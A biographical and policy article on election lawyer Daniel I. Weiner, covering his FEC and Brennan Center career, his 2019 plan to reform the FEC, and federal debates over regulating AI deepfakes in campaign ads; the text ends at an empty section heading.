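# Daniel I. Weiner: career in election law and work on AI in elections

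## Education, law practice, the FEC and the Brennan Center

Daniel I. Weiner is an American election lawyer who directs the Elections and Government Program at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University School of Law. He works mostly on campaign finance law, which governs who may give and spend money in elections and what they must disclose. He is part of debates about artificial intelligence because he already worked on campaign ads, which can now include convincing false footage of candidates made with AI tools. In 2023 and 2025 he co-wrote proposals for laws on election deepfakes.

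A deepfake is video, image or audio of a person's likeness or voice that someone has generated or substantially altered with deep learning, which trains large neural networks on examples. A cloned voice of a senator confessing to a crime is a deepfake. The wider class of manipulated media also includes real recordings altered with ordinary editing software, such as a clip of the senator slowed down until the speech sounds drunk. People drafting a law have to choose which class to regulate, because a rule on deepfakes alone would not cover the slowed-down clip.

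### Campaign finance law, the FEC and the Brennan Center

Federal campaign finance law limits how much a donor may give a candidate, bars foreign nationals from spending on campaigns, and requires candidates, parties and political committees to report where their money comes from. It also requires some campaign ads to carry a disclaimer saying who paid for them.

The Supreme Court struck down a large part of this system in 2010 with *Citizens United v. FEC*, which allowed corporations and other outside groups to spend unlimited sums on elections. A federal appeals court then lifted the limits on donations to political committees that do not give to candidates or coordinate with them, which led to super PACs. Reported outside spending in federal elections rose from about $163 million in 2010 to more than $2 billion in 2020, according to figures that Weiner (2022) gave a Senate committee in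 *Testimony of Daniel I. Weiner*. Because 2010 was a midterm year and 2020 a presidential one, a fairer comparison is with the 2018 midterm, when spending was $546 million, more than three times the 2010 total.

In *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court upheld disclosure requirements by a vote of 8 to 1. Requiring political spenders to identify themselves has therefore had a firmer constitutional basis than limiting what they spend, which helps explain why reformers such as Weiner put so much effort into disclosure. But the disclosure rules have large gaps. Groups other than candidates, parties and political committees have to report only their spending on ads that expressly call for a candidate's election or defeat and on "electioneering communications", which are paid broadcast, cable or satellite ads that depict or name a federal candidate shortly before an election and reach that candidate's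 voters. Most online ads fell outside both categories when Weiner testified in 2022.

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) is the US agency that administers federal campaign finance law and enforces it in civil matters. It maintains the public database of campaign money, writes regulations, audits committees, investigates complaints, imposes fines, and issues advisory opinions to people who ask whether something they plan to do is legal. No more than three of its six commissioners can belong to the same party, and nearly every substantive decision requires four votes.

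The Brennan Center is a private institution that takes sides on legislation. In its National Law Review profile, *Brennan Center for Justice at NYU School of Law*, it calls itself part think tank, part public interest law firm and part advocacy group. It describes itself as nonpartisan, and it works on voting rights, criminal justice and presidential power as well as campaign finance. Its link with NYU does not make its positions the university's, and Weiner's 2022 testimony carried a note that it did not purport to give the law school's views.

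### Law school, a clerkship and private practice

Nearly all the public information about Weiner's early career comes from biographies that he or his employer supplied to congressional committees, publishers and event organizers. The biographies agree with one another, but they share whole sentences, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are accurate. Nothing in them looks doubtful, though they mostly lack dates.

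The U.S. House of Representatives posted the fullest version of Weiner's biography for a hearing on September 25, 2019. He graduated magna cum laude from Brown University in 2001; the Brennan Center's current biography adds that his degree was in history, with honors. He received his law degree, cum laude, from Harvard in 2005. At Harvard he was an executive editor of the *Harvard Civil Rights–Civil Liberties Law Review* and co-articles editor of the *Harvard Journal of Law & Gender*, both student-run journals. These posts may suggest that he was more interested in civil rights than in money in politics at the time.

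After law school he clerked for Judge Diana E. Murphy of the US Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit, which covers seven states from the Dakotas to Arkansas. Clerks research cases and help judges draft opinions, usually for a year or two.

He then joined the Washington office of the law firm Jenner & Block. An early biography, preserved on the LittleSis database, lists him as an associate. He must have worked there between his clerkship and 2011, when he went to the FEC. He litigated at trial and on appeal, advised clients, and did unpaid work, particularly on LGBTQ rights.

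He also belonged to the firm's Election Law and Redistricting practice group (redistricting is the redrawing of electoral boundaries). This is the first sign of election law in his career. The LittleSis copy and the 2019 House biography mention the group, but the Brennan Center's current version omits it and mentions "regulatory clients" instead. None of the biographies names a case he worked on for the group, so it is unclear how much election law he practiced before he reached the FEC.

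### Senior counsel at the FEC, 2011 to 2014

Weiner was senior counsel to Commissioner Ellen L. Weintraub at the Federal Election Commission from 2011 to 2014, according to NPR's October 2025 story *The Federal Election Commission is down to 2 members*. Weintraub, a Democrat, had been on the commission since 2002.

Weiner worked for one FEC commissioner, helping her decide how to vote and how to explain her votes. The commission's own lawyer is a separate official, the general counsel, whose staff recommend to all the commissioners whether to pursue a case.

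According to his biographies, he helped Weintraub with her share of running the agency and advised her on federal campaign finance law (chiefly the Federal Election Campaign Act), the Administrative Procedure Act and the First Amendment. The Administrative Procedure Act governs how federal agencies make rules and how courts review their actions, and the First Amendment limits how far any government can regulate political spending. All three apply when someone proposes that the FEC write a new rule about the content of campaign ads, because the commission needs authority under the statute, must follow the right procedure, and must write a rule that would survive a First Amendment challenge.

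Every biography that describes Weiner's FEC job in detail mentions that his boss, Weintraub, chaired the commission in 2013. Weiner (2019), in *Testimony of Daniel I. Weiner*, told a House committee that the chair rotates every year and "carries little authority", and that all the sitting commissioners share responsibility for management. So her term gave him a closer view of how the agency ran, but it did not put her in charge of it. He considered this arrangement one of the FEC's faults, and told the committee that the agency's design gave it no real leader.

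In a footnote to his 2019 testimony, Weiner disclosed his old job with Weintraub and said that the experience "informs" his views. Weintraub was chairing the FEC again when he testified that summer. His inside knowledge of the agency comes from the office of a Democratic commissioner, which doesn't make his account wrong, but Republicans who served there have described the agency differently. Bradley Smith, a Republican appointee from 2000 to 2005, told NPR that the FEC "takes a bum rap" and that inaction in a case does not show a failure to enforce the law.

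Weintraub remained a commissioner until 2025, when President Trump dismissed her, which she and many experts consider improper. Other departures left the FEC short of the four members it needs to act, and it stopped most of its work on May 1, 2025. Weiner told NPR that this was the third such lapse in a decade, and that the new element was a White House openly hostile to independent agencies. When the stoppage was almost a year old, he was more pessimistic, saying in NOTUS's *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question* (2026) that there was "a very real risk" that the FEC would be reduced to collecting data. In the same article, Sean Cooksey, a former Republican chair of the FEC, rejected the premise that more regulation of political speech is good.

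### From counsel to director at the Brennan Center

Weiner had probably moved to the Brennan Center by mid-May 2014. His author page at The Daily Beast, which carries an article dated May 13, 2014, describes him as "a counsel" at the Center. If the description is as old as the article, he changed jobs in early 2014, which fits NPR's end date for the FEC post. The article criticized a Wisconsin judge's ruling that Governor Scott Walker's campaign had been free to coordinate its advertising with independent groups. At this stage Weiner focused on money in politics, the only subject listed in his LittleSis biography, which describes him as counsel in the Center's Democracy Program.

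By September 2019 he was senior counsel in the same program, and his work had expanded to government ethics, redistricting and fair courts. He also litigated and helped federal and state legislators draft bills. He had written or co-written several reports on campaign finance, most recently a plan to reform the FEC.

His next title was deputy director of the Center's Election Reform Program. It appears in two undated biographies, Just Security's *Daniel Weiner* and NationofChange's *Wendy R. Weiser and Daniel I. Weiner*. The NationofChange page shows May 21, 2025, but that is only the day's date at the top of the website, and Weiner had been a director for at least almost three years by then. He probably became deputy director between the 2019 hearing and the summer of 2022, assuming that a deputy director ranks above a senior counsel and below a director. The biographies add election security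 to his subjects and list a post outside the Center, as chair of a committee that hears attorney discipline cases for the District of Columbia's Board on Professional Responsibility.

Weiner was director of the Elections and Government Program by July 19, 2022, when he testified for the DISCLOSE Act. The bill was written to make any organization that spends $10,000 or more on campaign-related activities name the donors who gave it $10,000 or more for those activities. The official hearing record, the Senate Rules Committee's *S. 443, The DISCLOSE Act* (2022), also lists him as director. The testimony shows how hard it can be to separate Weiner's views from his employer's. It appeared under his name alone, but it opened with the Brennan Center's support for the bill, and a footnote credited five of the Center's staff with helping to prepare it.

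In that footnote Weiner called himself "a director" of the program, which had more than one. An older Brennan Center staff list names Weiner and Chisun Lee as directors of Elections and Government, with Lawrence Norden above them as senior director. Lee has since become the Brennan Center's deputy executive director, and Norden is now vice president of the program.

Weiner is still director, according to the Center's biography of him, and NOTUS used the same title in the spring of 2026. Norden introduced himself as vice president that August in an interview with Justin Hendrix, *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026). Weiner is therefore not the program's sole head, since Norden holds the senior title and their responsibilities overlap. Norden leads work on campaign funding, the security of election infrastructure, and disinformation and foreign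 interference, according to his Brennan Center biography. Weiner's biography lists money in politics, voting and elections, and government ethics. Both biographies include campaign money, but neither explains how the two men divide that work.

Neither list includes AI. When Hendrix asked how it fitted into the program's work, Norden began with the people who run elections, who he said have faced threats of violence because of misinformation, some of it involving AI. The week before, the Center had published a brief that Norden co-wrote on whether AI fights or fuels election disinformation. Weiner had come to the subject from campaign finance. Money in politics is the only field that appears in every biography listing his subjects, from his first years at the Center to the present.

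## Campaign finance reports and the 2019 plan to reform the FEC

Weiner's first reports for the Brennan Center dealt with the consequences of *Citizens United*. The case began when a conservative nonprofit of that name wanted to show a film attacking Hillary Clinton during the 2008 primaries, when federal law barred corporations from paying to broadcast such material close to an election. The Supreme Court reasoned that the government may limit political spending only to prevent corruption, and that spending done independently of a campaign does not corrupt the candidate. Two months later, an appeals court applied the same reasoning to donations in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, the ruling that led to super PACs. It concluded that donations to a group that only spends independently cannot corrupt candidates either. A super PAC's right to raise unlimited money therefore depends on staying independent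 of the candidates it supports.

*Citizens United Five Years Later* (2015), which Weiner wrote alone, argued that the ruling had mainly helped a very small group of wealthy individuals rather than the business corporations that many critics had worried about. Later that year, in *Stronger Parties, Stronger Democracy*, he and his colleague Ian Vandewalker proposed helping political parties compete with outside groups, partly by loosening some rules on party money. *Electoral Integrity in Campaign Finance Law* (2017), a law review article with Benjamin Brickner, argued that the government's interest in the integrity of elections provides a constitutional basis for regulation besides preventing corruption.

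In 2019 the Brennan Center published *Fixing the FEC: An Agenda for Reform*, a white paper on the agency where Weiner had worked. Weiner, its only named author, doubted that the commissioners could carry out an ambitious new campaign finance law even if Congress passed one.

### How a complaint dies in a 3 to 3 vote

After the Watergate scandal, Congress wanted an agency to police campaign money but feared that whichever party controlled it would use it against the other. As a compromise, Congress created the evenly divided commission and the four-vote rule. The president nominates commissioners and the Senate confirms them, but by custom party leaders in Congress choose them. According to Weiner, this arrangement worked for most of the agency's history because opinions on campaign money did not closely follow party lines. Once most Democrats wanted stricter rules and most Republicans opposed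 them, ties became common.

A tie vote among the commissioners blocks an investigation, as it did in a case that the paper calls "notorious." A donor had admitted setting up a company, W Spann LLC, solely to hide a $1 million contribution to the super PAC backing Mitt Romney's 2012 presidential campaign. In enforcement cases, the FEC's general counsel hears from the accused and recommends whether to find "reason to believe" that someone broke the law. This is a low threshold, well short of a finding of guilt, but four commissioners must agree that a case meets it before the agency can investigate.

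The commissioners took more than four years to vote on W Spann. In February 2016 they split 3 to 3, and the case ended without an investigation, although all six appear to have agreed that the donor had broken the law. The three Republicans objected that donors had not had fair notice of how the rules applied to such companies. Weintraub voted to go ahead with the case. It was pending for much of Weiner's time in her office, so he probably saw part of the delay.

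A tie also leaves the disputed rule in place. Commissioners who think a rule is foolish can refuse to enforce it, but they lack the four votes to repeal it. Weiner used this to argue that deadlock hurts Republicans too, citing a Republican proposal to loosen the rules on party fundraising that had made no progress since 2015.

### The figures on deadlock and delay

The paper's main enforcement figures come from the office of Ann Ravel, then a Democratic commissioner. The FEC deadlocked on 4.2 percent of regular enforcement cases in 2006 and 37.5 percent in 2016, a roughly ninefold increase that the paper understates as "more than seven-fold". Ravel was involved in the dispute, but the paper notes that her data fit earlier studies. It also says that almost all the votes on which the commissioners agreed in 2016 concerned housekeeping, minor violations or frivolous complaints.

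Penalties in enforcement cases fell from roughly $5.5 million in 2006 to less than $600,000 in 2016. This comparison exaggerates the decline because in 2006 the mortgage company Freddie Mac paid what was then the largest fine in the FEC's history.

The best evidence of deadlock is the Brennan Center's count of all 1,996 requests for advisory opinions the FEC had received. Before 2008, the commissioners failed to agree on at least one question in an average of 4.9 percent of requests a year. From 2008 to 2017, the average was 24.1 percent. The Brennan Center also says requests fell from 147 in 1980 to 13 in 2017 because of the agency's reputation for gridlock. But deadlocks did not become common until decades after 1980, so gridlock can explain only the last part of that fall.

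Successful cases are also slow. The FEC took two and a half years to fine Jeb Bush's super PAC almost $400,000 for accepting an illegal $1.3 million from a company controlled by a foreign national. An email from the candidate's brother had documented the violation. People who have done nothing wrong often wait a year or more for the agency to clear them.

The same stalemate stopped the FEC from updating its regulations. Its main transparency rules for internet ads dated from 2006, and more than nine years after *Citizens United* its regulations still did not mention super PACs. In 2018 the commissioners unanimously agreed to propose new rules on "paid for" disclaimers for online ads, but failed to finish them.

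### What Weiner proposed

Weiner's central proposal was to cut the commission from six members to five, with three votes enough for most major decisions. Each major party could hold two seats. The fifth would go to someone who had not belonged to, donated to or represented either party for at least five years, such as a former judge. That member would serve four years instead of six, so that every president could nominate one. Weiner's reason for the change to five was that an odd number prevents ties, and he noted that the Securities and Exchange Commission and other independent regulators already have five members. An advisory panel with members from both parties would recommend nominees, and its advice would become public when the president sent a name to the Senate.

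He also wanted the president to choose the chair. The chair would appoint most senior staff, prepare the budget and run the agency day to day, but would still have only one vote on policy and enforcement. He argued that nobody was accountable for management under the existing system. The FEC, for example, had gone more than five years without a permanent general counsel.

Weiner also proposed limiting how long commissioners can stay after their terms expire. The law lets them remain until a successor arrives, and all four commissioners in office when he wrote the paper had served for more than a decade. This keeps out new people. It also makes commissioners less independent, because the president and Senate can replace them at any time if they cast an unwelcome vote. Weiner would allow one reappointment and then a holdover of a year or two at most.

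Weiner's plan would allow investigations to proceed without majority support from the commissioners. The director of a new enforcement bureau would need votes from both a Republican and a Democratic commissioner to be appointed. The director would decide whether to open an investigation, and the commissioners would have two weeks to overrule that decision by majority vote. The W Spann case, which ended under current law because a majority did not support it, would have gone ahead unless a majority voted to stop it. The director could also issue subpoenas, after a week in which commissioners could object. The commissioners would still decide whether to seek a penalty, and would have to vote within 45 days of receiving the director's recommendation.

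Weiner wanted the courts to limit further delay. The law already lets a complainant sue if the FEC takes no action for 120 days, but judges usually defer to the agency on how it uses its resources. He would extend the deadline to a year, give the accused the same right to sue, and let judges examine the case itself and order the FEC to act or dismiss it. Courts would also fully review any dismissal involving more than $50,000. Commissioners could no longer avoid that review by citing "prosecutorial discretion", an agency's freedom to choose which cases to pursue.

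The remaining proposals are more routine. The FEC would regain the power to audit committees at random, which Congress removed in 1979 after complaints about nitpicking. Weiner argued that auditing only committees with visible errors in their reports catches small local parties with sloppy bookkeeping but rarely leads to audits of super PACs. He would make the system of fixed fines for late reports permanent and extend it to reports it did not yet cover. He also wanted to raise the FEC's budget of roughly $71 million a year, since the enforcement bureau would need staff.

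The paper cites Weiner's years at the FEC as part of the expertise behind these recommendations, but it includes no anecdotes from them. Its evidence from inside the agency comes from interviews and documents. The interviewees included Weintraub, Weiner's former boss, and Michael Toner, a former Republican commissioner who complained that political operatives of both parties want clear rules and cannot get them. In all, the Brennan Center consulted more than a dozen former commissioners, staff members and outside specialists.

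### The danger of partisan enforcement

The even split exists to stop one party from using the FEC against the other, and a five-member commission would remove that protection. Bradley Smith, the former Republican commissioner, testified against the change in February 2019. Critics like him expected the "independent" member to be secretly partisan and to give the president's party a third vote, enough to investigate its opponents.

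Weiner conceded that presidents would probably pick independents who broadly shared their views, and he thought that reasonable. To prevent real abuse, he relied on the five-year rule, the advisory panel and the requirement that both parties approve the enforcement director. He also argued that the existing protection was weaker than it seemed. The law only limits each party to three commissioners. Letting the opposing party's leaders choose the other three is a custom, which a president could ignore.

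President Trump's actions have since shown that Weiner was right about the custom. His firing of Weintraub in 2025 was the first time a president had removed a commissioner from the opposing party, according to Massoglia's *Money in Politics Roundup* (2025). A year later he nominated two Republicans and no Democrat, and Democratic senators protested in a letter included in the Office of Senator Padilla's *Padilla, Schumer, Colleagues Blast Trump for Nominating Only Republican Commissioners*.

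But the same events make Weiner's plan look riskier than it did in 2019. The paper assumed that a president could remove commissioners only for cause. Under its plan, a president who ignored that limit would also choose the chair and the tie-breaking independent, and three votes would be enough to bring a case. Current law requires four votes, so the president's party always needs at least one from outside the party. The choice of enforcement director would still need support from both parties, which is probably the plan's best protection.

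### H.R. 1 and the 2019 testimony

Much of the plan was already in H.R. 1, the For the People Act, a large Democratic bill on voting, ethics and campaign money. The bill would have created a five-member commission with a chair chosen by the president, stopped commissioners from staying on indefinitely after their terms expired, and let the agency's staff open investigations unless a majority of commissioners objected. The House passed it in March 2019 with no Republican votes, and Mitch McConnell, the Republican Senate majority leader, refused to allow a vote on it. Democrats reintroduced it in 2021, and the House passed it again, but Senate Republicans blocked it with a filibuster.

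Weiner endorsed the bill on behalf of the Brennan Center when he testified to the Committee on House Administration on September 25, 2019. He asked for three additions from his paper: the separate enforcement division, the right of accused people to sue over delay, and the option of one reappointment. By then, the FEC was down to three commissioners, one short of a quorum.

He urged Congress to fill the seats without waiting for reform. He said even a divided commission could finish the disclaimer rules for online ads and advise campaigns on paying for protection against hackers. It could also punish illegal foreign spending and correct what he considered a legal error in Special Counsel Robert Mueller's report on Russian interference. In that report, Mueller had doubted whether damaging information from a foreign government counts as an illegal campaign contribution. According to the Congressional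 Research Service's *Federal Election Commission*, the Senate restored the quorum in 2020, but the commission lost it again when Commissioner Caroline Hunter resigned that July.

### The FEC in late 2026

At the start of December 2026, the FEC had only two commissioners, both Democrats: Shana Broussard and Dara Lindenbaum. The stoppage that began in May 2025 had become the longest in the agency's history, and the FEC went through the 2026 midterms unable to penalize anyone. More than 300 cases were waiting, and nearly a third were approaching the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties, according to *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026).

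Trump's two Republican nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, cleared the Senate Rules Committee on a party-line vote on December 1. The full Senate planned to vote on December 7, and Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, thought their confirmation likely. If confirmed, they would give the FEC four members, two from each party, so every important decision would have to be unanimous.

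The AI industry has become a large political donor. Weiner told The Nation (2026) in May that "the lack of any real limits" had created an opportunity for industries with a clear agenda, including AI and crypto. The magazine reported that 14 super PACs with AI or crypto funding had raised more than $321 million. AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to super PACs and to groups that do not disclose their donors, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). The two main AI networks have different aims. Leading the Future has money from OpenAI's president and investors, while Public First, whose donors include Anthropic's chief executive, says it favors tighter regulation. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported in late October that the two networks together spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent $21.3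 million of that supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, in a Democratic primary for a New York seat in Congress.

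## The 2023 request that the FEC regulate deepfake campaign ads

In 2023, the advocacy group Public Citizen asked the FEC, Weiner's former agency, to declare that an existing ban on "fraudulent misrepresentation" covers deceptive deepfakes in campaign ads. Its first petition failed that June because the commissioners split 3 to 3 on whether to invite public comment. The three Republicans objected to a technical omission in the petition, according to Roll Call's *Effort to regulate ‘deepfake’ political ads moves forward* (2023). Public Citizen filed a second petition on July 13, and in August all six commissioners voted to seek comments on it.

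Public Citizen wanted the FEC to amend its regulation so that the ban would apply when candidates or their agents used deliberately false AI content to misrepresent an opponent. A candidate could avoid the ban by stating clearly in the ad that AI had generated the content and that the events were not real. Parody that did not deceive voters would also be exempt.

### What 52 U.S.C. 30124 forbids

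The statute contains two bans. The first applies only to federal candidates, their employees and agents, and organizations they control. They may not fraudulently claim to speak, write or otherwise act for another candidate or party on a matter that damages that candidate or party. The second prohibits anyone from asking for contributions while falsely claiming to act for a candidate or party.

Congress had in mind the 1972 presidential campaign, when operatives for President Nixon published documents they falsely attributed to Senator Edmund Muskie, a possible opponent. A forged letter on Muskie's stationery is an easy case because readers would think his campaign had sent it.

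Deepfakes are a harder case. A Senate candidate might release a video in which her rival appears to admit taking bribes. *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2023), the FEC's notice inviting comments, sets out Public Citizen's view that a candidate who makes a rival appear to say something he never said is pretending to speak for him. Opponents of the petition replied that she has lied about what her rival did but has not claimed that the video came from him. If the video ends with a notice that her campaign paid for it, viewers know who is responsible.

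Even on Public Citizen's reading, the first ban would miss many deepfakes because it does not apply to super PACs or other independent groups. Public Citizen (2023) acknowledged this in its comment to the FEC and presented a rule as a first step. The Institute for Free Speech (2024), which opposed the petition, discussed the petition's two examples in its comment. In one, Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign had posted fake images of Donald Trump hugging Dr. Anthony Fauci, the sort of conduct the proposed rule would cover. In the other, a fake news outlet had used a cloned voice to make a candidate for mayor of Chicago appear to condone police brutality. The federal statute would not have applied to that clip, whoever made it, because it concerned a city election.

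### The Brennan Center's comment

The Brennan Center submitted a comment on October 16, 2023, the last day of the comment period, urging the FEC to grant the petition and begin a rulemaking. It wanted the rules to cover deliberately deceptive AI content that candidates use in ads to impersonate rivals or that third parties use to impersonate candidates and raise money. The Center argued that federal campaign finance law already let the FEC address both uses, but it conceded that comprehensive regulation would probably require Congress to act.

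The two situations match the statute's two bans, but only the first was seriously in dispute. Allen Dickerson, a Republican commissioner, thought the FEC had no power to regulate deepfake ads in general. But even he accepted at the June meeting that it could act against false claims to be raising money for a campaign, according to Roll Call's *FEC deadlocks on whether to govern deepfake campaign ads* (2023). The FEC had already won such a case in 2010, against the founder of a "Republican Victory Committee" who raised nearly $50,000 by implying that it represented the Republican Party. A scammer who used a candidate's cloned voice to collect donations would break the same law.

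Supporters relied on the comparison with the Muskie forgeries to address impersonation in a rival's ads. In Truthout's *FEC Faces Calls to Regulate Deceptive AI in Campaign Ads*, Varsha Midha, a law student who helped Harvard's Election Law Clinic draft comments for the petition, said that if Nixon's operatives had used a deepfake of Muskie instead of his stationery, only the tools would have been different. The comparison is persuasive for a deepfake that passes as the victim's own message, such as a fake video announcement from his campaign, but less so for an attack ad that contains fabricated footage and openly names its sponsor.

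### The case against a rule

Sean Cooksey, the FEC's Republican chairman in 2024, gave the fullest statement of the opposing view in *Concurring Statement of Chairman Sean J. Cooksey*. He argued that the statute covers only false claims about whom a speaker represents, and that the FEC had long read it that way.

His best evidence was a set of old enforcement cases. In the 2000 election, the campaign of a Republican congressional candidate, Matta Tuchman, mailed a letter attacking her Democratic opponent under the letterhead and return address of the Orange County Democrats. The only sign of its real source was very small print on the back flap of the envelope. The FEC found reason to believe the campaign had broken the law. But in a 1993 case it found no violation in a satirical mailer that falsely attributed statements to a candidate, because a disclaimer identified the real sender. It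 reached a similar result in 2014 over a website that damaged a candidate, Aanestad, without suggesting that he was responsible for it.

Under these precedents, a candidate could probably run a deepfake of an opponent legally if the ad carried an accurate "paid for" disclaimer. A 2002 explanation of the rule, which Cooksey quoted in a footnote, offers some support for the other side. The FEC's example was a candidate who distributes letters containing damaging statements and fraudulently attributes them to an opponent. A deepfake also attributes damaging statements to an opponent, but the example fits a forged letter much better than an attack ad, and the later cases favor Cooksey.

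He also argued that bills in Congress to ban deceptive AI content or direct the FEC to regulate it showed that the agency did not already have the power. This argument is weaker because two of the bills he cited would have applied to any person, which goes well beyond what Public Citizen requested. They are therefore weak evidence of whether existing law covers deepfakes made by candidates.

The Institute for Free Speech argued that false depictions of candidates should be left to defamation law and the courts. Its chairman is Bradley Smith, the former commissioner who had opposed Weiner's kind of FEC reform in 2019. He and his colleague Eric Wang also considered the word "damaging" too vague to enforce except when someone falsely claims to act for a campaign. They cited a robocall before the 2024 New Hampshire primary that used a clone of President Biden's voice to urge people not to vote.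 Because Biden and his party had opposed holding that primary, Smith and Wang asked how the FEC could tell whether the call damaged him. This difficulty seems exaggerated, since in 2002 the FEC had defined damaging communications as those intended to suppress votes for the person misrepresented, and a call telling Biden's supporters to stay home fits that definition fairly well.

Opponents doubted the FEC's competence as well as its authority. Commissioner Trey Trainor, a Republican, asked in the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence is free speech, let’s treat it that way* (2024) how much AI in an ad would be too much. Cooksey noted that the FEC had never handled an enforcement case or advisory opinion involving AI, and called the concerns mostly theoretical. He also thought a rule would probably violate the First Amendment.

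The lack of experience was a reasonable ground for caution in 2024, but it has since become a much weaker one. By October 2026 there were more than 200 known political ads made with AI, according to *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026). The lack of technical expertise was never a complete answer to the request, because the FEC would need to understand AI content to judge complaints about it, with or without a new rule.

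### The decision of September 19, 2024

The petition drew more than 2,000 comments, and the commissioners took over a year to decide. On September 19, 2024, they declined to open a rulemaking and adopted an interpretive rule, which explains how an agency understands existing law and creates no new obligations. Two Democrats, Shana Broussard and Dara Lindenbaum, and two Republicans, Dickerson and Trainor, had proposed it. It passed 5 to 1. Weintraub, Weiner's former boss, cast the only dissenting vote, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Created Political Ad Use Limited by Decades-Old Law, FEC Says* (2024).

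The partisan deadlock that Weiner had described in 2019 therefore does not explain this result. Lindenbaum had already agreed with Dickerson in June 2023 that the FEC lacked jurisdiction to issue such regulations, although she voted to hear from the public. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy*, discussion at the September meeting suggested that most commissioners thought they needed new legislation before writing broader rules on AI. The five-member commission in Weiner's plan would probably have reached the same decision, since it would have been applying the same statute.

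The FEC's interpretive rule, *Fraudulent Misrepresentation of Campaign Authority* (2024), calls the statute "technology neutral". A candidate who falsely claims to act for a rival breaks the law whether they use a deepfake or a forged signature. This rules out any argument that an old statute cannot apply to new technology, though neither side in the dispute had relied on one. Cooksey himself accepted that the ban already covered AI content that met its terms.

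The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns* (2024) pointed out that the commissioners did not decide whether a deepfake of an opponent's words or actions is in itself a fraudulent misrepresentation. They described the legal test as whether someone fraudulently claims to act for another candidate or party, which leans toward the narrow reading. Future cases would have to settle the matter. The interpretive rule does not bind the FEC or anyone else, and it does not require disclaimers on AI-generated ads.

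When the draft appeared, Public Citizen's co-president Robert Weissman accused the FEC of preparing to "punt" on a simple request, in *FEC’s Spineless ‘Compromise’ Proposal Leaves U.S. Elections Vulnerable*. Lindenbaum and Broussard (2024), the two Democrats behind the draft, called it "a small piece of the puzzle" in *Statement of Commissioners Dara Lindenbaum and Shana M. Broussard* and hoped that Congress would pass more comprehensive legislation. They cited Brennan Center research on what states were doing.

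The FEC had little time to settle the question through individual cases before it lost its quorum in 2025. A dispute in the 2026 midterms resembled the one Public Citizen had described. Representative Derrick Van Orden, a Wisconsin Republican, posted an AI-generated video that falsely showed his Democratic opponent, Rebecca Cooke, saying that she wanted to profit from corruption. Her lawyers sent him a cease-and-desist letter, which Smith and Wang had recommended as the normal first step. Van Orden responded publicly with an AI-generated video of a duck yelling "cease and desist", according to Walker (2026), in *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats*. Cooke could still sue, but a lawsuit is unlikely to finish before the election, which is weeks away.

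### The Federal Communications Commission proposal

While the FEC was considering the petition, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, cable and satellite services, proposed requiring disclosure of AI-generated content in political ads. Its Democratic chair, Jessica Rosenworcel, announced the proposal in May 2024, and the agency published it that August as *Disclosure and Transparency of Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content in Political Advertisements* (2024). Radio and television stations, along with cable and satellite operators, would have to ask political advertisers whether their ads contained AI-generated content. If an advertiser said yes, the station or operator would disclose this on air and in the public file it already keeps on political ads. The FCC did not propose to ban any content.

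On September 19, the day of the FEC's decision, the Brennan Center (2024) sent the FCC a comment signed by Weiner, Yasmin Abusaif and Eric Petry. They supported the proposal as an extension of familiar campaign finance disclosure, such as "paid for" disclaimers. They argued that disclosure helps voters judge a message without stopping anyone from speaking. They expected the extra work for broadcasters to be negligible, since stations already handle disclaimers and keep records of political ads.

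Their main criticism was of the FCC's definition, which would have required a notice for any ad with AI-generated content, however trivial. They feared that viewers would learn to ignore such frequent notices. They wanted to limit the rule to content generated or altered so heavily that a reasonable viewer would get a substantially different idea of what had happened. But they also wanted it to cover deceptive content made with ordinary tools such as Photoshop, which the FCC's definition might miss. Their version of the notice would say that the ad had been substantially manipulated "by artificial intelligence or other technical means". Stations would also need a policy requiring advertisers to answer truthfully when asked about manipulation.

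In the comment, Weiner and his colleagues read the FEC's new interpretive rule narrowly, writing that it probably covered deepfakes only when one candidate pretended to act for another, or when someone used a candidate's identity to raise money. Most ads covered by the FCC proposal would fall into neither group. This reading helped their case, because opponents claimed that the FCC was intruding on the FEC's jurisdiction. It was also a retreat from the Center's 2023 comment, which had sought a rule against deceptive impersonation in rivals' ads.

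Cooksey had warned Rosenworcel that parts of her plan fell under the FEC's exclusive authority and would "sow chaos" in the coming election, according to ABC News' *FCC pursues new rules for AI in political ads*. He also believed that the FEC had no power to write special rules for deepfakes, so his position left only Congress able to act at the federal level. Weiner and his colleagues replied that the FCC had long imposed its own safeguards on political ads alongside the FEC's. They agreed that a comprehensive solution would probably have to come from Congress, but saw no reason for the FCC to wait.

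Brendan Carr, the FCC's senior Republican, voted against the proposal. In *Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr, Dissenting*, Carr (2024) objected to new controls on political speech "at the eleventh hour" and linked them to an initiative backed by the Democratic National Committee. In October 2024 he predicted that the FCC would not finish the rule before the election (Neenan, 2024, *AI in Political Ads Rule Unlikely Before Election*). The FCC did not finish it in time, and adoption became much less likely when Carr later became chairman.

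By December 2025, Carr was planning a separate proceeding on whether to create a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules, according to Roy (2025), *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says*. That proceeding concerned AI developers, whereas Rosenworcel's proposal concerned political advertisers and the stations that run their ads. In October 2026, weeks before the midterms, the use of AI in political ads was still unregulated at the federal level, as Dale Leal reported. Even if the FCC had adopted Rosenworcel's proposal, it would not have covered Van Orden's video, because he posted it on X.

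## Proposals for deepfake election laws, 2023 to 2025

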